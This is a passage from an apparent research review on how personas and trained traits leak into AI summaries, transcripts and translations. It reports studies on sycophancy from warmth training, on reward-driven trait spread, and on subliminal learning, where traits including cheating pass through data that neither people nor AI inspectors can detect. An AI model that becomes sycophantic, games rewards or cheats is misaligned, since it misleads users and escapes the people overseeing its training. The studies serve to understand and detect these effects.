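The choice of standard affects which personas seem harmful. Rosa, the columnist persona who distrusts anyone in office, would probably write something like the second summary. That summary fails the neutral standard, but it could be more faithful to the author than the default, which might have dropped the attack altogether. If the column had praised the council for ending the cap, Rosa might make the summary sound suspicious of the council, which would fail both standards. In a test that used only columns attacking people in office, Rosa could therefore seem to make summaries more faithful just because she happens to share the writers' distrust.

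A bland corporate persona might have the opposite problem, removing the anger from a victim's statement or a campaigner's speech even if it does well by the neutral standard on every article. The persona's effect would be easy to miss because the browser audit suggests that models often remove anger without any persona.

Even the instruction "You are an unbiased assistant" is ambiguous. It can mean that the model should add no slant of its own, which both sides of the dispute would accept, or that it should also remove the slant in the source, which only one side wants. The deployer may not have noticed the difference, but the model has to follow one reading when it summarizes the column about the rent cap.

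A persona can also describe the reader instead of the writer. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tailored meeting summaries to people with different roles and goals. Before the model chose what to include, it answered nine questions about what the reader knew and needed. A GPT model rated the resulting summaries as better suited to their readers than summaries from role-play prompts. If someone requests a summary for an engineer and the model leaves out the budget discussion for that reason, the omission is a requested adaptation. Rosa's persona describes only Rosa, so the model has no reason to think the reader wants a different selection of facts.

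## Transcription by people and by speech models

Transcription leaves less room for choice than summarizing, so if a persona changed a speaker's words in the transcript, the change would be an error rather than a matter of taste. No published study appears to have tested whether giving a speech model a persona changes its transcripts. The closest evidence comes from people whose expectations affected what they wrote down, and from models whose prompts varied in other ways.

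### One police interview, two transcripts

In 1995 a public defender in California asked the linguist Mary Bucholtz to compare a police transcript with the videotape it was made from. The client had confessed to burglary, and the defender believed the police had coerced him. The client's fiancée was also in custody, and he had offered to confess in return for a kiss from her.

In the police version, the officer says he won't "make you deal with anybody", which sounds protective, but Bucholtz heard "make a deal with anybody", which sounds like bargaining. The officer then agrees to arrange the kiss. The police version marks the next words as unintelligible, but Bucholtz heard the client ask for a promise and the officer reply, "Not before we talk." The judge received a revised transcript, but the prosecution still won its argument that the confession was voluntary, and the client went to prison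 for life under the state's three-strikes law.

Bucholtz (2000), in *The politics of transcription*, argues that no transcript is neutral, because somebody has to decide what was said and how to write it down. Bucholtz admits that this applies to the article's own transcript too, since Bucholtz was working for the defence and the only other person who checked it was the defender. Bucholtz does not think the police transcriber set out to flatter the officer. Someone listening to a poor recording may hear what they expect to hear.

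### Court reporters and African American English

Court reporters in the United States must show at least 95 or 98 percent accuracy, depending on who certifies them. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested whether reporters in Philadelphia reach that standard with speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. The 27 participants were a third of the city's official court reporters. Nine native speakers of the dialect recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. The reporters heard each sentence twice, then had ten seconds to write it down and paraphrase it in "classroom English". Jones and Kalbfeld describe the experiment in a blog post with the same title.

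On average, the court reporters got 82.9 percent of the words right, but only 59.5 percent of the sentences. In 31 percent of cases, their errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where it happened. In one example from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), a speaker said, "That cop partner been got transferred." A stressed "been" means something happened long ago, but the court reporter heard a name and wrote, "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred."

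Most of these errors probably came from the reporters not knowing the grammar, since they paraphrased only about a third of the sentences correctly. Attitudes sometimes caused errors too. Some reporters replaced a racial slur that the speaker had used to mean "I" because they didn't want to write it. One of the resulting transcripts read "He got home" when the speaker had said that he himself got home. Avoiding the slur changed who got home, and a polite persona might cause the same kind of error.

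The error rates may not apply to a whole day's testimony. The researchers chose sentences for their dialect features and played them without context, which made the task harder than usual. But the recordings were clearer than the audio the reporters were used to in court, and the reporters heard them twice, which doesn't happen with live testimony.

### How a persona could reach a transcript

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) explains that speech recognition systems used to combine separate parts. One part matched the audio to speech sounds, another matched sounds to spellings, and a language model picked the most likely words. Many newer recognizers, including OpenAI's Whisper, do all this in one network. The usual measure of their accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The best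 system on a public leaderboard scores about 2 percent on speech read aloud and 5 to 12 percent on spontaneous speech.

Whisper accepts a short text prompt, which OpenAI suggests using to correct names and acronyms that the model often gets wrong. Whisper treats the prompt as if it were the preceding part of the transcript, so it tends to copy the prompt's spelling and punctuation but doesn't follow instructions such as "You are a pirate."

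General models that accept audio, such as GPT-4o and Gemini, can take a full system prompt along with the recording. For example, *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) gives its models the role of "an expert speech and language analyst", although it tests their answers to multiple-choice questions, not their transcripts.

A persona could affect a transcript during decoding, when the model turns audio into words, or later, when a second language model cleans up or formats the draft. A persona might therefore still leak into the transcripts of a product that uses Whisper if the product sends Whisper's draft to a chatbot with a character.

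### Prompts that change what a model hears

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested how prompts affect transcription. Four audio models transcribed recordings of eight people with dysarthria, a disorder that can make speech slurred or slow. The models transcribed each recording without a prompt and with each of three prompts, all of which asked for a verbatim English transcript.

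All three prompts reduced GPT-4o's word error rate for the most severely affected speakers, from 60.1 percent to between 52.9 and 54.5 percent. Without a prompt, it transcribed 38 of 284 recordings in another language. For example, it turned "Usually minus several buttons" into the Welsh-looking "Lygau mae sawl bacyns". For the least affected speakers, its error rate was about 1 percent with or without a prompt.

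Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with a prompt. For moderately affected speakers, its error rate rose from 22.5 percent without a prompt to 23.2 percent with the shortest prompt and 27.1 percent with the longest. The researchers ran each recording only once per prompt, at the models' default settings, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Two other experiments limited the role of chance. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, set to vary as little as possible, transcribe English medical dictation under two prompts. The prompt that asked it to transcribe "more carefully" lowered its error rate by 2.53 percentage points, from 17.65 percent. In *AHAMask* (2025), typing the instruction in capital letters raised the error rate of the audio model SALMONN to 12 percent, partly because the model began to repeat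 itself.

*Reducing Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-based Speech Recognition Through Learnable Projection* (2026) also found that small changes in a prompt's wording changed the error rate, by up to 13.6 percent in relative terms. However, the study used a separately trained model for each prompt, so its results can't show how a finished model would react to a new prompt.

If capital letters can change a transcript, a paragraph about a pirate probably can too. But the persona might only make the model slightly more or less accurate, as any other change of wording might, without the pirate's character showing in the transcript.

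### Words that nobody spoke

A recording constrains a model's transcript least when it contains little speech. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in 2023, about 40 percent of them from people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. About 1.4 percent of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. One speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people". The researchers judged 38 percent of the inventions harmful because they described violence, made false claims about people, or imitated an authority such as a newscaster. Inventions were more common in recordings with a larger share of silence or background noise.

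The researchers gave Whisper no prompt, so a persona can't have caused any of this. Whisper also improved quickly, and in December 2023 it invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings where it had done so before. Services from five other companies invented none. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time.

Later tests used recordings with no speech, for which the correct transcript is blank. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that a newer version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3 percent of such recordings in tests by Barański and colleagues (*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, 2025). Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9 percent for the same version on a different set of sounds, and reduced it to 27.3 percent by adjusting the model's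 internal activity (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). The problem extends beyond OpenAI's models. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four other recognizers, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, wrote text for 25 to 36 percent of noise-only files, while its own model did so for 4.5 percent.

Whisper sometimes adds phrases that nobody said, such as "Thank you for watching!", which suggests that it produces familiar phrases from online video when the audio contains no speech. An audio model with a persona might produce the persona's phrases instead. For example, a model told to act as a cheerful radio host could insert "Hello, listeners!" into the transcript where a witness was silent.

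### Clean-up by a second model

Many systems now pass a speech recognizer's draft to a language model for correction. A persona can probably affect the transcript most easily at this step, because the language model may be an ordinary chatbot that works from the draft without access to the recording.

*Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collects failures from a plain request to correct a draft transcript and output only the corrected text. Given the draft "where is the nist hotel", the model replied to the speaker with "Sorry, i can't answer this question" instead of correcting the transcript. In other cases it rewrote an ungrammatical sentence or continued a literary passage beyond the end of the recording.

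Fang and colleagues don't report how often this happened. *SpeechMapper* (2026) gives some indication for a simpler task, in which Llama-3.1-8B only had to repeat correct transcripts from a standard set of about 2,600. The model made serious errors on nine, correcting the text or completing passages, some of them from the Bible. The researchers had already tuned the prompt to prevent such errors, so a less careful prompt might produce more.

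Kudryavtsev and colleagues directly measured how often a model damages correct text. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash correct its own draft transcripts of Russian and English speech, with and without the audio. Without the audio, it introduced errors into 13 to 32 percent of the error-free drafts, depending on the set of recordings, compared with 1 to 3 percent with the audio. In one case it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". In another, Whisper had misspelled the antifungal drug oxiconazole as "oxyconosol", and Gemini changed this to OxyContin, an opioid.

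Some of the damage was only a change of spelling. The prompts used with and without audio also differed, but that is unlikely to explain the damage, because the prompt used without audio was stricter and told the model to leave doubtful passages alone. A second model, Voxtral, rarely edited anything and didn't show the same pattern, so the result may not hold for other systems.

The overall error rate can hide such damage. When the model cleaned up drafts of the medical recordings without audio, it changed more correct words to wrong ones than it corrected. The total number of errors still fell slightly, but only because the model also removed extra words from the drafts. A persona could likewise turn correct words into wrong ones without raising the total.

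These experiments show that clean-up models sometimes paraphrase, but none measured whether the models make angry or rude speech milder. A model given a polite customer-service persona could plausibly do this to a recorded complaint.

### Hesitations, dialect and "the best English possible"

Whoever produces a transcript must choose whether to keep hesitations, even when every word is right. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared transcripts from six commercial services, dated October 2023. Most removed fillers such as "um" by default, but Amazon's did not. Whisper sometimes removed repeated words as well.

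Either a verbatim or a cleaned-up transcript can be right, depending on who will use it. If a person with aphasia says "H- h- he he wanted to", a colleague reading the minutes may prefer "He wanted to", while a speech therapist needs the original. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) therefore treats the choice as a setting to control. Removing the stumbles is what the client requested if they asked for clean text, but an error if they asked for a verbatim record.

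Bucholtz found that a newspaper had edited a Black panelist's words inconsistently in its transcript of a 1992 radio discussion, held after a jury acquitted the police officers charged with brutality against Rodney King. An editor told Bucholtz that the staff turned "broken English" into "the best English possible". They expanded the panelist's "you're" to "You are", which made him sound stilted, but kept his "ain't" even though he then repeated the point with "not". They also cut more than sixty lines from the middle of his argument, which made it seem less logical than it had been on air.

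A polished, professional persona could lead a model to make the same kind of corrections, and a folksy one could lead it to keep every "ain't" for flavour. If the client had ordered a verbatim transcript, the polished persona's deletions would be a leak, even though the speaker said every word that remained.

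## Personality traits that spread through training

Training can also give a model a polished personality, with no persona instruction in the prompt. The developer may intend it for only one setting, such as casual chat, but training adjusts the same weights the model uses to translate and summarize. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of a trait that spread this way.

### Goblins and the "Nerdy" personality

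After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began looking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed several uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to check for those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words appeared in metaphors, and nobody was very worried about them at that point.

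Goblins became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that many of them were in replies to users who had chosen "Nerdy", then one of ChatGPT's ready-made personalities. Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", and the parts that OpenAI has published don't mention creatures. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 percent of its "goblin" mentions. The average Nerdy reply therefore had nearly 80 times as many goblin mentions as the average reply without that personality. But a third of the mentions were in replies without the Nerdy prompt, so the prompt couldn't fully explain them.

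OpenAI next examined its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and highly rated answers become more likely. Researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to help compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The score OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it rated the answers with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. A score unaffected by these words would have done so in about half. The figure measures how often these answers scored higher, not by how much.

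OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but researchers found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. As an invented example, suppose a model starts by mentioning goblins in 100 of every 10,000 Nerdy replies and 2 of every 10,000 others. If both rates triple, goblins still appear in only 6 of every 10,000 other replies. Few users would notice them, and the model was never rewarded for them.

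Later training could reinforce the habit. Developers often reuse a model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. If a playful answer with a goblin scores well, the model writes more answers like it. Some of these become examples for the next round of training, which teaches the model to mention goblins even if the original reward is gone. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

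OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the mentions. It also published a command that removes this instruction, for users who want the model to mention goblins.

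The GPT-5.5 result is good evidence that a trait can outlast the persona it came from. The evidence that the Nerdy reward started the trait is strong but circumstantial, because OpenAI doesn't report training an otherwise identical model without that reward.

OpenAI also doesn't report separate figures for translations or summaries, so we can't tell from its account whether a goblin ever appeared in one. In most translations, a stray goblin would be obvious to anyone who had read the source. Training and instructing the model to avoid the word could cause errors that are harder to notice. For example, a Spanish folk tale might feature a *duende*, which often means a goblin, and the model might translate it as "elf" instead. That error would trace back to a nerdy chatbot personality that OpenAI had once offered.

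### How rewards amplify other traits

The Nerdy reward was meant to favour playfulness, not mentions of goblins. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes how a trait can become more common because it tends to occur in answers that score well for other reasons. The paper uses the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to track how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next.

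For goblins, let *s* be 1 if a reply contains one and 0 if it doesn't, and let *T* be the average of *s* over all replies, weighted by how likely the model is to produce each one. Let *ω* be the factor by which one step of training changes a reply's probability. The change in *T* is then the covariance of the two:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive if replies with goblins become more likely relative to the rest. Suppose 10 percent of replies contain a goblin and a training step makes each of those 1.2 times as likely. Their share rises to 12 percent, so the covariance is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. The covariance is the same whether the scoring system favoured the goblin itself or the joke around it.

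Soubki and colleagues first tried this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality. Training made a trait more common if it tended to accompany good answers and rarer if it tended to accompany poor ones. If no answer had the trait to begin with, training couldn't increase it. By the same reasoning, a reward for a combative personality could make "rammed" more common in translations only if the model already used the word occasionally.

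They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding it only for correct answers. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the share of suggestions that were right ranged from 10 to 90 percent across versions of the experiment. They measured how much incorrect suggestions swayed the model's answers on a separate set of questions. The equation's estimates closely followed the measured changes.

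The equation is true by definition if *ω* is the actual change in each reply's probability, so the experiment shows only that researchers can estimate this change from samples. It doesn't show what caused the change, or why rewarding mentions of goblins under the Nerdy prompt also made them more likely without that prompt.

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues address causes more directly in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several models and training set-ups. They mainly want to understand how harmful traits arise, which researchers have mostly debated qualitatively. They predict, for example, that for a given amount of computing power, more varied training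 favours strategies that work in many settings, such as aiming for a high score whatever the task. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a toy mathematical model.

The prediction concerns strategies for earning rewards, and a personality isn't necessarily such a strategy. If the prediction does extend to personalities, a manner that scores well in chat, essays and coding would spread further than one that scores well only in small talk. Training on translation could work against a leak if the scoring system compares the output with the source and penalises additions. The framework doesn't show which effect would be stronger in a particular model.

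Developers can also spread traits deliberately. In another experiment from 2026, OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits, including concern for human welfare, into a model's wider training. The examples covered realistic situations in health, education, law and other fields. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and improved on dozens of other evaluations, including tests of deception and harmful advice. Truthfulness might also spread to summarizing, but a model that gives more honest advice won't necessarily summarize a source more faithfully.

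### Warmth and factual errors

Some effects of a trained personality can't be found by searching for a particular word, as a developer can do with "goblin". Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier manner makes models less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the exact meaning. They then trained five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

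The original and warm versions of each model answered the same four sets of questions, and the warm versions made more errors on every set. Error rates rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.

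The gap also depended on what else the user wrote. The table shows how much higher error rates were for the warm models than for the original models.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong answer the user believed | 11.0 |
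| The question, a wrong belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

Several checks suggest that warmth caused the decline in accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so rewriting and retraining alone didn't cause the decline. Warm replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Nor had the warm models simply become less capable, since they did about as well as the originals on a test of school mathematics and a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although the smallest model did worse on the second.

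One weakness is that GPT-4o may have changed more than the tone when it rewrote the replies. The researchers checked a random sample of 50. If some of the other rewrites turned "No, that's wrong" into something more accommodating, the models would have learned to give way as well as to sound friendly. The result would still matter to companies, which could easily make the same mistake in their own character training, but it would be weaker evidence about warmth itself.

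None of the tasks was a translation or a summary. The models had to answer from memory, and they could agree with a user's wrong belief. In a translation, the facts are already in the source, which should make such errors less likely. The stable results in mathematics also suggest that warmth doesn't affect every task. Ibrahim and colleagues say it remains unclear which features of a task trigger the problem.

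The effect of sadness suggests looking first at requests from distressed users. For example, someone might write, "I'm scared, please translate this letter about my mother." The letter says *La quimioterapia no ha funcionado*, "The chemotherapy has not worked." A warm model might translate this as "The chemotherapy hasn't worked as well as hoped", which suggests that it did some good. The family could make decisions based on that sentence and would have no reason to suspect it, because it sounds like something a considerate doctor would write.

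Putting the same warmth instructions in a system prompt produced similar effects in the three models tested, but they were weaker and less consistent. For this trait, training appears to have had the stronger effect.

### A love of owls in lists of numbers

A bilingual relative could notice the softened sentence about chemotherapy, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a persona can also affect output in ways a reader can't detect.

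Researchers gave a model, the "teacher", a system prompt saying that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers and trained another copy of the original model, the "student", on the rest. The student was not given the owl prompt, yet the share of the time it named the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 12 percent before training to more than 60 percent afterwards. A student trained on numbers from a teacher without the prompt showed no comparable change, so the persona caused the shift, rather than practice with numbers.

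The effect also occurred when teachers wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, although *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) notes that it was strongest with numbers. It disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The lists therefore probably did not contain a hidden message about owls, since any model trained on them could in principle have learned it.

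Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the base model matters. A simplified version of the argument starts with a student whose weights are θ and a teacher whose weights are θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change made by training. Their outputs on some input then differ by roughly *J*Δ, where *J* describes how sensitive the output is to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to make its output more like the teacher's, its weights change by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply the step by Δ:

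Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so along that direction the student either moves towards the teacher or stays at the same distance. This is true whatever the input was about, so if Δ contains a preference for owls, imitating the teacher's numbers can pull the student towards that preference. If the two models had started from different weights, Δ would no longer be a small change from the student's starting point, and the argument would fail.

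The theorem covers a single small training step and doesn't show how strong the effect will be after thousands of them. It also assumes the teacher's weights were altered, whereas the owl teacher had the student's original weights and a different prompt. Work by Blank and colleagues helps explain the prompted case. As *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises it, the teacher's system prompt has almost the same effect as adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. During training, the student learns to add a similar vector by itself.

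### Why nobody can see the owl

A persona about owls changed which numbers the teacher wrote when continuing a list, a highly mechanical task that the persona should not affect. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to a few places where a model with the persona would choose a different digit from a model without it. When they excluded those places from training, the student no longer acquired the trait.

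A person reading the lists would find nothing wrong, because every number is an acceptable continuation. The persona affects only how often certain digits appear in certain places, and a reader would need to know what the model usually produces to notice the difference. Cloud and colleagues also had language models inspect the data, but the models didn't detect the persona's influence either.

It is debatable whether this counts as a persona leak. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a cat version of the standard prompt for these experiments, which tells the teacher to imbue its answers with its love for the animal. A teacher that somehow put its love of cats into a list of numbers was arguably following instructions. But whoever asked for the numbers wanted only numbers, and whoever trained the student on them didn't want it to pick up a love of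 cats.

A model has less freedom when translating than when listing random numbers, but it still chooses between equally good wordings, such as "despite" and "in spite of". If a persona shifted those choices slightly, the translation would still be faithful and wouldn't harm its readers. But if a developer trained another model on thousands of such translations, that model might pick up the persona's traits. The experiments with numbers and code make this plausible, but they don't show that it happens with translations.

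### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile in open models. They used LoRA, a common method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. A setting called the rank determines how much the add-on can learn. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. When they trained all of a model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

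The effect also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher named a wolf, all at rank 32. Before training, they did so 8.9 percent of the time. The Qwen and ChatGPT prompts were each two sentences that gave the model's name and maker and described it as a helpful assistant.

| Prompt during training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
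|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

A student that had trained with the ChatGPT prompt named a wolf almost every time it saw that prompt again, and almost never when the prompt called it Qwen. In other tests, Nief and colleagues activated the add-on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its prompt, which restored most of the effect. A deployer could therefore remove such a trait accidentally by rewriting an unrelated sentence of the prompt. Two customers of the same model could also reach opposite conclusions about whether it has the trait.

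The evidence doesn't fully support the claim that subliminal learning is a product of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works. Ibrahim and colleagues, who used it to make GPT-4o warmer, describe it as training all the weights. If they are right, the strongest examples of subliminal learning came from the same kind of training that removed it in the open models.

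In another follow-up study, *Beyond Owls* (2026), students learned skills as well as preferences from unrelated data. Their accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent, more than with any system prompt the researchers found. Students trained only on numbers from a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of their attempts at a game. Transfer may not always require a shared base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the teacher's answers covered a broad range of subjects.

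A student sometimes acquires a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures how often this happens and finds that traits transfer in clusters. Similarly, Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine. A developer who checked only for the original trait could miss this. It is also unclear what a student has learned when it names an owl. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that most experiments used teachers that liked the thing in question, so they can't distinguish a preference for owls from a tendency to mention them. The difference would matter in a translation, since a model that mentions a government more often doesn't necessarily view it more favourably.

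### Traits in a judge's scores

The goblins spread through a reward and the owls through a teacher's outputs. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two routes. In its experiment, a student model trained only on its own answers, which were scored by a judge model with a hidden trait. The student acquired the trait from the scores alone. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference between the scores of judges with and without the trait. Their explanation also uses a covariance, this time between the judge's scores and how much each answer's probability changes as the student moves towards the trait.

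This matters for character training, which often relies on a model's judgments. In Anthropic's character training, for example, Claude 3 ranked its own replies. Developers choose which trait to ask about, but the rankings could also reflect other traits. The experiment used scores and Anthropic used rankings, so the same transfer may not occur in Anthropic's training.

A model that judges translations during training could also pass on its persona. Suppose a developer uses a chatbot with a friendly character to score thousands of draft translations for accuracy. If the chatbot gives slightly higher scores to gentler wording, a translation model trained on those scores will learn to soften what it translates, even though its prompt never contained a persona instruction. OpenAI could trace the goblins because the rewarded answers contained the word "goblin", but a search of these drafts would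 find only ordinary translations, some slightly gentler than others.

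## Whether a persona can be confined by instruction

A developer who finds a persona leaking into translations usually can't retrain the model, but can add a line to the prompt saying that the character applies only to conversation. No published study appears to have tested such an instruction on translations. In the closest study, *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues changed one trait of an imaginary person and checked whether that person's unrelated choices stayed the same.

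### Simulated people who change during an experiment

Researchers and companies sometimes have language models play survey respondents or customers, which is cheaper than recruiting people. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes how the character a model plays can change depending on what is being tested. For example, a model might play a 30-year-old man who tries one of two automated health coaches. If the coach uses technical terms, the model may start playing a serious athlete, and if the coach keeps things general, it may play someone less active. A researcher who compares the man's satisfaction with each coach is then comparing ratings from two different characters.

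Lin and colleagues recommend specifying more about the person in the prompt, so that the model has less to fill in. Adding details relevant to the experiment reduced the problem, but less relevant details helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse.

Ren and colleagues tested whether this remedy also works for someone who has no preference to specify. In one example, a simulated user chooses between two sales regions with the same expected sales, one variable and one stable. The user's attitude to risk should decide this choice. The same user also chooses between two phone cases with the same price, fit and grip, one vivid tangerine and the other muted pewter, where attitude to risk should make no difference. The researchers needed both questions because a model that ignored the persona completely would pass the phone case test.

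### Measuring the shift

Ren and colleagues ask each question twice, once for a user who likes risk and once for a user who avoids it, and keep everything else the same. They then calculate the total variation distance between the two sets of choices. If *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities of choosing option *x* under the two personas, the distance is

TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Suppose the model chooses tangerine over pewter 70% of the time for the risk-lover and 45% of the time for the cautious user. The distance is ½ × (|0.70 − 0.45| + |0.30 − 0.55|) = 0.25, which with only two options is the change in how often the model chooses tangerine. Ren and colleagues count anything above 0.15 as a shift, so this model's colour choice has shifted with the user's attitude to risk.

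A model that picks pewter 90 percent of the time for both users scores zero, so the measure doesn't require someone with no colour preference to choose each case half the time.

Lin and colleagues warn that this distance has a noise floor when estimated from a sample of answers. Two batches of 20 answers from a model that is equally likely to choose either of two options will differ by 0.125 on average, which is close to the threshold. Ren and colleagues avoid this in their main tests by reading exact probabilities from open-weight models. They also vary the order and labels of the options and calculate the distance separately for each arrangement, so that opposite shifts can't cancel out.

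### A stated preference and no preference

The researchers first left the unrelated preference unstated. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 16 everyday questions about things like wallpapers and notification sounds. Adding a liking for risk to an otherwise cautious profile made all eight choose the showier option more often, by an average of 43 percentage points. In the two models tested with other traits, punctuality or attention to detail affected these choices much less.

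The effect seems to come from the meaning of the trait rather than the word "risk". When the researchers gave five open-weight models an invented trait, "DAX-7", defined by examples of risky choices, the shift was about as large as before. Models probably learn from ordinary text that adventurous people like bold colours, and apply this when the prompt leaves the colour preference open. This is a reasonable guess about an unspecified person, so the shift doesn't yet show a failure to follow instructions.

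The main test therefore specified the preference. It used 477 "worlds", each consisting of a question and a rule for answering it, under which the main trait has no effect on the unrelated choice. Some paired risk with colour, and others paired patience with a liking for audible feedback from devices. The prompt either omitted the unrelated preference, included a definite one, such as a strong preference for muted finishes, or described the user as having "no consistent leaning".

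| Model | Average distance, nothing stated | Average distance, no preference declared | Worlds that shifted, definite preference | Worlds that shifted, no preference declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.53 | 0.48 | 3.6% | 52.0% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 1.7% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.65 | 0.27 | 1.3% | 37.7% |

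Stating a definite preference in the prompt almost eliminated the shifts, but when the prompt declared no preference, 37.7 to 76.3 percent of worlds still shifted. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. For Qwen3, the declaration hardly reduced the average distance. The remaining shifts almost always went in the same direction as when the prompt stated nothing (1,237 of 1,240 cases), so the models were still applying the original association.

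A test that states a definite preference is easier than it looks. A model told that the user likes muted colours can pass by choosing pewter every time, even if it hasn't learned to keep risk out of the decision.

The 477 worlds provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse 40 question texts, and the researchers had also used nearly all of those texts when choosing their prompts. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 160 new questions and a slightly different set of models, and the gap remained. When the prompt declared a definite preference, at most 1 of 320 comparisons shifted, compared with 51 to 81 percent of questions when it declared none.

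The size of the gap varied. When the models chose between red and blue of equal intensity, none of the 40 questions shifted for OLMo-2, three shifted for Qwen3, and 39 shifted for Gemma-2. A persona may therefore leak into one choice and not another, depending on what the model associates with the persona.

### Models that report the right answer and shift anyway

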